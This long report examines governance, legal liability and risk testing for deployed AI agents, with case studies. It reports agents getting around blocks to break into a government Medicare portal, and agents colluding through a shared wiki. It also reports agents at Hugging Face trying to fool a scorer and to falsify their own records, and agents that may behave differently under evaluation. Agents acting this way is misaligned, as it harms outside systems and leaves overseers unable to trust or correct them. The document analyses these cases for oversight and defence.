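The operator has the most duties because it chooses what the agent can access and can see the whole sequence of actions. The user has few duties, and these should cover only what the operator let the user see. The clerk never saw the bank account. If an approval screen had shown her both names and she had clicked "approve", she would bear some of the responsibility. Under a staff policy that makes users responsible for everything their agents do, the clerk would be blamed for an error she had no way to prevent.

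A small operator can't force a developer to publish its tests, but it can ask for contract terms, mainly access to the agent's steps, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a statement of who pays when the agent acts wrongly. If the developer refuses all of them, the operator should use the agent only for tasks where it could afford the entire loss.

### Two official texts

The payment scenario comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2026. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

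- *Privilege risks* come from access that is too wide, or from someone impersonating an agent.
- *Design and configuration risks* come from an insecure set-up, such as permissions that the system checks only once.
- *Behaviour risks* include shortcuts, misread instructions and deception.
- *Structural risks* arise when an error spreads through connected agents and tools.
- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can reconstruct or explain a decision. The agencies put the payment scenario here.

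The recommended practices cover an agent's design, development, deployment and operation in turn. Each part names the developers, vendors or operators who need it most, but none addresses users. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They don't propose who should be responsible, so they leave their own payment scenario unresolved.

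The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which describes agents working in critical infrastructure and defence and recommends approval procedures for high-stakes actions. An organisation that took the advice literally would seldom need those procedures. The advice makes more sense alongside the conclusion, where the agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, extending an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing them after failures. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

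An operator still has to decide what counts as low-risk. A better test than the task's name is whether the company could reverse or tolerate the worst thing the agent's access allows. "Summarise our invoices" sounds harmless, but an agent with a payment tool could cause a great deal of damage while carrying it out.

Singapore published its own text earlier. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed a framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. The announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from 22 January and lists four dimensions:

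1. Assess and limit the risks in advance, by choosing suitable uses and restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable, by defining the checkpoints at which a person must approve.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of permitted services.
4. Enable end users to take responsibility, through transparency and training.

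IMDA revised the framework on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revision adds case studies and covers multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias.

Both texts are voluntary and create no penalties. Both recommend narrow access, testing and human approval for important steps. The six agencies cover attackers in much more detail, including cryptographic identities, stolen keys and compromised tools. Singapore gives more attention to the people who use agents. In its announcement, MDDI stresses that humans are ultimately accountable and includes training and information for users. It does not restrict agents to low-risk tasks. An operator of the payment agents who followed Singapore's approach would ask who approves a payment and whether that person understands what the agents do, while one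 who followed the agencies' approach would ask whether agents should be making payments yet.

A voluntary guide can still have legal effects. A customer can write it into a contract, and a court deciding what a careful company would have done may look at what official bodies had published. The agencies state that their guide is general material and not legal advice.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but many of its duties don't apply yet. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, which use one in their work. These are roughly the developer and the operator. The Act has no separate category for agents. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and don't cover most office agents.

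The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging, write instructions for deployers and make human oversight possible. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and tell the provider.

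These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The report agent and the payment agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then, but an agent that ranks job applicants would. This distinction matters for general office agents because, under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A manager can make such a change to an agent by typing one sentence, whereas changing conventional software usually takes a project and a budget. Operators should therefore list the high-risk uses among the forbidden actions in their standard instructions.

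The Act also requires a supplier whose tool forms part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, although agents rely on many such tools.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including reporting serious incidents, but these duties leave gaps. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI responded that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according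 to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

Under the EU's data protection rules, the organisation responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The rule applies whether a person or an AI agent caused the breach, so a company whose agent emailed 40 customers' names to outsiders may have to report it.

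### Who pays for the loss

The law of agency makes one person, the *principal*, answerable for what another does on their behalf. It doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because in common-law countries an agent in this sense has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An operator can't pass responsibility to its software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

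Agency law is still a useful guide to what can go wrong, and Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it this way. A human agent often knows more than the principal, has discretion, may be disloyal and may delegate the work to someone else. AI agents raise the same problems. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. A company can dismiss a dishonest employee or pay an honest one a bonus, but neither measure works on a language model. Incentives and enforcement therefore have to target the companies behind the agent.

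One way to do that is to claim *negligence*, which requires showing that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused foreseeable damage. In the payment example, each of the four parties could argue that another's failure caused the damage, and without a task record the claimant may be unable to prove otherwise. Foreseeability is getting easier to prove, because after the incidents of 2026 an operator can hardly claim that nobody could have expected an agent to get around an obstacle. US state officials already use language similar to that of negligence. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) accuses OpenAI of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and threatens decisive action.

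*Product liability* requires proof that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A new EU directive explicitly extends it to software, including AI, for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a company's financial loss or a breach of privacy alone, so it would help neither the company that paid the wrong supplier nor the 40 customers. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025.

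The company would first ask Harbour Supplies North to return the money, and then read its contracts. Courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability in their standard terms. The operator would probably bear whatever it couldn't recover, which is reasonable for the failures it could have prevented. But the tool supplier, which could have fixed the search at the lowest cost, might pay nothing and would have little financial reason to change the search.

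### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it turned to a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

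The agent found that the portal's server would run instructions sent through the public reporting form without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent repeatedly met blocks and found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

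| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report vulnerabilities to Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
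| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days to the email, apparently because it combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.)

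The government's first account of the other sites was too optimistic. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three of them appeared entirely normal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

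At that parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that telling people early is better, even with partial information, and agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none, and that it would report any it did find within days. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

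The Australian government responded on 10 November by accepting 18 recommendations from a review that it has not published in full. It plans a safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and a bill in 2027. Much of this is less definite than the announcement suggested. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review sets no reporting rule and no start date.

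Officials will also examine a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as applying to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by a model it developed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. Marles said in September that the breach raised the question, and Albanese did not answer it directly in November. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

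### Which duty failed

OpenAI built the agent, ran it and gave it the task, so it had the duties of developer, operator and user, and no second company could notice a lapse. It failed to contain the agent, which had internet access and had been asked a question whose answer might not have been public. OpenAI then took 54 days to find out what the agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone.

Services Australia was the outside party in the last row of the table of failures. It had left an exploitable flaw in an old portal, didn't notice the intrusion, and took more than five days after the email arrived to shut the portal down. These are ordinary security lapses that a human attacker could also have exploited.

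The delay in giving notice is the hardest failure to excuse. Better containment would have prevented the breach, but stopping agents from finding unexpected routes is a difficult technical problem, whereas sending a warning is simple. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, and the portal stayed online for another 34 days with a flaw that anyone else could have found. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia only needed to know that its server was accepting instructions from strangers, and it could have done the validating itself.

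No Australian rule set a deadline for notification. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that it was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI found this breach by searching billions of old runs, and the week before the October hearing it said its wider review was costing more than US$500,000 a day. A law that punishes whatever such a search turns up would give other companies a reason not to search. That seems to be why the Australian review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report promptly. A sensible rule would be lenient about breaches that a company finds and reports itself, but strict about any delay in reporting them once found.

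The planned Australian duties would change little in the payment example, because the six obligations that Bot Mutiny lists, including security controls, rapid notification and independent evaluation, all fall on AI companies. A firm that buys an agent and gives it too much access would remain under existing law.

### Whether agents need new institutions

One side of this dispute holds that existing rules are enough if people follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because agents are software running on ordinary networks. The Medicare case offers some support for this view, since Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and closing the flaw in the portal would have stopped it. Computer intrusion is already a crime in Australia, and courts already hold whoever uses software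 responsible for it. A law written specifically for agents might also be out of date by the time it takes effect.

The other side answers that those rules depend on a person knowing what was happening. Offences such as computer intrusion generally require knowledge or intent, and apparently nobody at OpenAI chose to enter the portal. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke made this point when he said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable steps. But that is a change to criminal law, which existing courts could apply without any new institution.

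The proposals for new institutions mostly concern visibility. An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's requests that shows who is responsible for the agent. A *public registry* would link these labels to companies and their contact details. The in-house register that the agencies recommend covers only a company's own agents, while a public registry would help people dealing with someone else's agent. The gym, the owner of the wiki and Services Australia were all in that position, and an identifier could have shown them whom to call. *Visibility into AI Agents* examines identifiers, monitoring and activity logs, and visibility is also one of Kolt's principles for governing agents.

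There are good objections to labelling agents and to a public registry. Criminals won't label their agents. An agent that controls its own requests could leave the label out, so the operator's network would have to add it. Websites might block every labelled agent, which would penalise honest operators. A public registry would show which companies use agents and for what, and whoever ran it would gain considerable power.

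In the Medicare case, an identifier would not have stopped the agent or alerted Services Australia to the intrusion. Afterwards, however, the agency could have used it to search its logs for every visit by OpenAI's agents instead of relying on OpenAI's description. A requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by 26 days. Neither measure would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company can avoid reporting by not looking for intrusions.

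The case for a public registry of all agents therefore looks weak at present. Identifiers for agents that visit other people's systems are cheaper and more clearly useful. The strongest case is for a single office that receives incident reports and has staff who know how to handle them. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for tip-offs and reached the Australian Signals Directorate after five days and the AI Safety Institute after nine. The planned Australian regulator could do this job if it finds the staff. In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for them.

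## Looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet

A company can make someone responsible for a failure they could have foreseen, but nobody has foreseen every failure. Checklists cover only failures that have already happened or that somebody has imagined, so a checklist for agents can't be complete. Checklists are still worth working through, because many of the incidents of 2026 involved familiar weaknesses.

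Any list of dangers is likely to be incomplete, partly because an agent can take so many paths. An agent with 15 tools can call them in 759,375 different sequences of five (15^5), even before counting what it writes in each call, and it chooses the sequence while it works. Its surroundings can also change, as when a supplier updates a tool or a partner company replaces its sales staff with an agent without telling anyone.

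Harm can also arise from interactions between companies' agents. Suppose a wholesaler's agent raises its price whenever orders increase, and a shop's agent orders more whenever the price rises, to buy before it rises further. Each rule is sensible on its own, and each company's records show only its own side, but together the agents drive up the price and fill the shop's warehouse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes such feedback loops among seven factors that can make groups of agents fail, and notes that the list may not be exhaustive.

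### Known dangers and undescribed ones

An operator can write a test for a known danger, such as prompt injection, and count how often it occurs, even if nobody has done so yet. If nobody has described a danger, the operator has no specific test to write or alert to set, and can only search broadly and limit in advance how much damage any failure could do.

Many of the dangers already listed still need to be measured. Baek and colleagues sort the known threats into 32 families, but the 22 attack studies they examined in detail focus mostly on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents, and only six tested several agents together. The sample includes only studies that released code, data or similar material, so researchers may have tested more than it suggests.

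Even well-informed people can expect the wrong things. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, described in August 2026 what she had got wrong before she started. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several subagents. She thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a garbled account of the summaries agents write for themselves. She also expected that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Instead, she found large teams of supposedly isolated agents trying to fool the scorer. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from them. Agents had also worked on ways to falsify their own records, and she had not seen sophisticated attempts at this before.

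Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion between agents 17 months before the incident, but an expert couldn't tell from the name how many agents would take part or what they would be trying to achieve. Cotra's account is one person's experience of one incident about which little was public at the time, so it can't show how often experts are wrong.

### Agents that coordinate unasked

Agents can cooperate without being instructed to and without a channel meant for messages. If two agents can write to the same place, one may save notes there for itself and the other may find them. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, unauthorised communication usually began this way.

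Lütje studied the German-language wiki on which other OpenAI agents wrote to each other between 24 May and 2 July 2026. He estimates that about 876 runs took part, though other ways of reconstructing the runs give between 800 and 1,400. The agents settled on common message formats within a day. Because the runs started at different times, an agent could sometimes have read an answer hours before it reached the same question. Yet Lütje found no robust link between coordination and progress. The agents mentioned their own termination in 537 page revisions but never discussed whether they were allowed to write on the wiki. A monitor searching for signs that they knew they were breaking a rule would therefore have found nothing.

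The wiki's records contain neither the agents' instructions nor the correct answers, so they can't show what caused the coordination or whether it helped. The study is also a single-author preprint that withdraws some of its earlier claims. But if the coordination was useless, operators can't assume agents will coordinate only when it helps.

Agents may also coordinate when a market or a queue rewards it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three seller agents set prices for ten rounds. The product cost each seller 10, the lowest price won the sale, and the sellers could message each other. No prompt mentioned cooperation. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the prompt also gave the sellers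 a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, the differences between prompts could easily be due to chance, and rising prices don't prove that the sellers had an agreement.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had three agents share a processor with enough cheap time for only two to finish. An agent that completed a stage could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to form an alliance that shut out the third, and one described itself as "creating an ally". When it cost $80, the alliance was only temporary. The researchers found that warnings in the prompt were often not enough, so changing the rules of the queue is probably the better remedy.

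Agents can also break a shared limit without coordinating. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company in which five service agents could each pay a customer compensation up to an individual limit, with a cap on the total. The payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. In a second simulation, restricted data reached someone who was not entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The agent holding the data never asked what that person was allowed to see, though it could have. Ma and colleagues designed these workflows to make such failures possible, so the rates don't apply to ordinary companies.

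### Tools that agents write for themselves

Some agents write small programs as they work and reuse them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which builds tools for editing and searching code while it repairs software. A tool the agent builds isn't on the operator's approved list when the agent first uses it, and it may run with all the agent's access.

A flaw in a tool that an agent writes may do no harm until the agent uses the tool for something else. In an example from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a user wanted a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The agent wrote a tool that only checked whether the address ended with the domain's name. Such a check would accept "evilbank.com" as part of "bank.com". In a later task where security mattered, the agent reused the tool to decide which addresses to redirect.

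*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), agents wrote tools meant to make agents safer, but on average more than 20% of the new tools had vulnerabilities when the model was DeepSeek or GPT-4o. Another model judged the code, so it may have missed some flaws and reported others that did not exist. Both figures depend partly on GPT-4o, which is much older than the models behind current agents.

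The simplest precaution is to delete any tools an agent has made when its task ends. This would have little effect on Live-SWE-agent, because it mainly reuses its tools within the same repair. If an operator wants to keep a tool, someone should review it like any other new software and test it again for each new purpose.

### Errors that memory carries into later tasks

Suppose the report agent assigns a large customer's sales to the wrong region. The total still matches the ledger, so the manager approves the report and the agent saves the run as a successful example. Next quarter, the agent retrieves the example and repeats the mistake, and the new report looks right partly because it agrees with the old one.

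*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which a faulty record shapes an agent's next run, and the agent then stores that run too. In tests on an agent called AgentDriver, every method of choosing what to store did worse than it did with error-free records. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls the problem "memory misevolution" and treats it as something that can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker.

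*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) argues that errors don't inevitably multiply, and *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) finds that some persist, others fade, and some return later, depending partly on how the memory is organised. A check of a single step can easily miss these patterns. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about entries that attackers plant, but it applies equally to honest mistakes.

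Deleting the faulty entry may not be enough, because later runs that followed it are in memory too. The operator has to trace and remove those, so memory entries need links to earlier entries, just as the task record does. Storing what a person actually checked also helps. In this example, the manager approved the report as a whole, but nobody verified the regions.

### Replanning until the system fails

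The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate to each other. A small flaw in coordination makes them repeatedly replan and hand over unclear subtasks, until the growing number of tool calls and messages strains the system. Some requests fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool. The tool's instructions compromise a second agent, which spreads false information and reaches sensitive data.

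A small flaw can have a large effect because, when agents replan, subtasks create more subtasks. Suppose each subtask leads to r new ones on average. If r is 0.9, one subtask grows to a total of ten (1 / (1 − 0.9)) and the activity dies out. If r is 1.1, the number of new subtasks rises by 10% a round, and the fiftieth round alone adds about 117. A test under light load would not reveal that a slightly slower database could push r above 1 by making more requests time out, which agents then retry.

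The agencies cite no incident or measurement for the scenario. The first half is plausible, since programs have long overloaded systems by retrying failed requests. The second half requires several more things to go wrong. Attackers can also deliberately cause endless reasoning loops, but the tests of this in Baek and colleagues' overview used single agents.

A task budget that includes the subagents' work, like the report agent's, stops the multiplication with little effort. Operators can also limit how many times agents may pass on a subtask. A failed request should return an explicit error that other agents' software will not accept as data.

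### Analysing the whole system

The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. For the report agent, an analyst would go through four steps.

1. *Name the loss to avoid.* Here, the board makes a decision based on wrong sales figures.
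2. *Draw who controls what, and what they learn in return.* The manager instructs the agent and approves its email. The agent reads the ledger and sends the report. Finance staff enter sales and refunds in the ledger.
3. *Ask how each action could be unsafe.* STPA uses the four questions in the table.
4. *Find out how each unsafe action could come about*, and add a rule that prevents it.

| Question | Answer for "email the report" |
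|---|---|
| Could taking the action cause harm? | The report contains customers' names |
| Could failing to take it cause harm? | The board meets without the figures |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The agent sends the report before finance has entered the last refunds |
| Could it stop too soon or go on too long? | The agent keeps sending corrected versions, and directors use different ones |

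Suppose the agent sends the report on 3 October, but finance doesn't enter the last refunds until 5 October. The totals match the ledger on 3 October, the address is correct and the manager has approved the email. The agent has obeyed every limit in its rewritten instruction, but the figures are wrong. The drawing from step 2 shows why. The agent isn't told whether finance has closed the quarter, the manager assumes that the agent checked, and finance may not know that an agent reads the ledger. The new rule blocks the mail tool from sending the report until finance marks the quarter as closed.

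The analysis depends on an accurate drawing, but agents can create connections that nobody drew, as they did on the wiki. The analyst should therefore draw a connection between any two agents that can write to the same place, even if nobody intends them to use it. The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, a version of the method for security, and CAST, a related method for finding the causes of an incident.

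### Tests that vary the surroundings

Hazard analysis is limited to dangers people can imagine, so operators also need tests that can reveal unexpected behavior. The agencies recommend testing agents at different times, with and without other agents present, and with different tools, models, access and levels of autonomy. They also suggest chaos testing, which means causing failures on purpose, such as by switching off a database while agents are using it.

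Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical, since ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations. But six well-chosen combinations are enough to cover all four on/off states of every pair of settings. These tests can reveal a danger that appears only when, for example, the agent has web access and another agent is present. The operator has to repeat each test many times because the agent's behaviour varies, and may still miss a danger that requires three particular settings.

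Results for one model or one danger are weak evidence about others. Ma and colleagues tested ten models on each of five dangers, and no model was the safest on all five. Working conditions also mattered, as the service agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often when they were under stronger pressure to perform.

Testers should also look beyond the failure they set out to find. After Ma and colleagues repaired their five workflows, the original failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. But an auditing agent that was free to report anything made 30 further findings in those runs. Fourteen were related risks, 14 were operational failures, and two were leads without enough evidence. A test that only checked whether the repairs worked would have missed these findings.

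An open-ended search can produce many vague complaints, so the auditing model should have to cite the steps behind each one. With that requirement, the citations in 80 of 81 findings pointed to actual steps in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text. A person still has to judge whether the steps support the finding.

### Learning from real use

When operators extend an agent's access and autonomy in phases, as the agencies recommend, it's best to change one thing at a time. If the report agent gets web access and a new subagent in the same week and then behaves oddly, nobody will know which change caused it.

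A phase should last for a set number of tasks rather than weeks. The quarterly report provides only four runs a year, so 300 real runs would take 75 years. The operator therefore has to rely mostly on simulated quarters, or have the agent prepare old reports again with its mail tool disconnected.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of seeing it that year. A hundred such companies would together see about ten cases a year, but they would recognise the pattern only if they shared their reports. The agencies want companies, developers and governments to pool threat information and agree on common categories for it.

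Fixed categories on a report form can hide a new danger, because whoever fills it in will choose the nearest existing category. A report should also describe in plain words what the agent did, what the company had expected, and which tools and other agents were present. It should include near misses too. Lütje's study suggests adding what each agent read and whether its task succeeded, because he lacked those records and could not judge the effect of the coordination without them.

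### What 300 clean runs establish

If an agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent test runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An agent that completes 300 such runs without a failure therefore has a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 tasks, though the true rate may be much lower. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

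The calculation depends on four conditions:

- *The runs are independent.* Thirty repetitions of each of ten tasks also make 300 runs. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, they are worth little more than ten runs, and the bound is about 26%.
- *Real use resembles the test.* If 5% of the company's tasks are of a kind that the test left out, the test says nothing about them. In the worst case, the agent fails at all of them and the overall rate is about 6%.
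- *The agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it.* The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and the UK institute could not exclude this in its own tests. More runs of the same test don't help.
- *The checker recognises every failure.* If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.

The last condition is the hardest to meet when nobody has described the danger. If the checker looks only for leaks and unauthorised payments, 300 clean runs put no upper bound on how often the agent sends a report before the quarter has closed. Operators should therefore have someone read a sample of the clean runs in full.

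### Waiting for evidence or restricting agents first

Operators have to decide how much to allow agents to do before they know the risks. One approach is to impose limits only after there is evidence of harm. Restrictions are certain to reduce how much work gets done, while many imagined dangers never materialise, and people who do the work by hand make mistakes too. A restriction can also guard against the wrong danger. Someone who had acted on Cotra's original expectations would have guarded the answer keys, which were not the main target.

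The agencies' advice to begin with low-risk tasks shows that they prefer to restrict first. Evidence of harm may appear only after the harm is irreversible, or may never appear if nobody is looking for it. Cotra personally thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, and that future agents may hide their tracks too well for there to be another clear warning. Her forecast is based on one extreme incident, but if it is even partly right, a lack of reported incidents will become weaker evidence of safety.

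The cost of each error depends on the task. Suppose web access saves $50 of staff time per report. If 1% of runs fail, access is worthwhile only if the average failure costs less than $5,000 ($50 / 0.01). If 0.01% fail, the limit is $500,000. After 300 runs without a failure, both rates are still possible. An operator whose failures would cost a few hundred dollars can allow access and record any failures, but one whose failures could cost $100,000 should restrict access until there is better evidence.

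Operators usually notice when they restrict an agent too much, because work stops and staff complain, though they won't learn whether the forbidden action would have been safe. If they restrict it too little, they may notice nothing until an outsider reports a problem. This is a reason to start with tight limits and loosen them in phases, at least for irreversible actions.

The limits should cover what agents can do, and not depend on predicting what they will try. Cutting off the agents' access to the internet and to every place where they could leave messages would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, regardless of their goals. Such limits also protect people who gain nothing from the agents' work, like the owner of the wiki. The $50 calculation leaves those people out, so an operator shouldn't use it to justify a risk that falls mainly on them.
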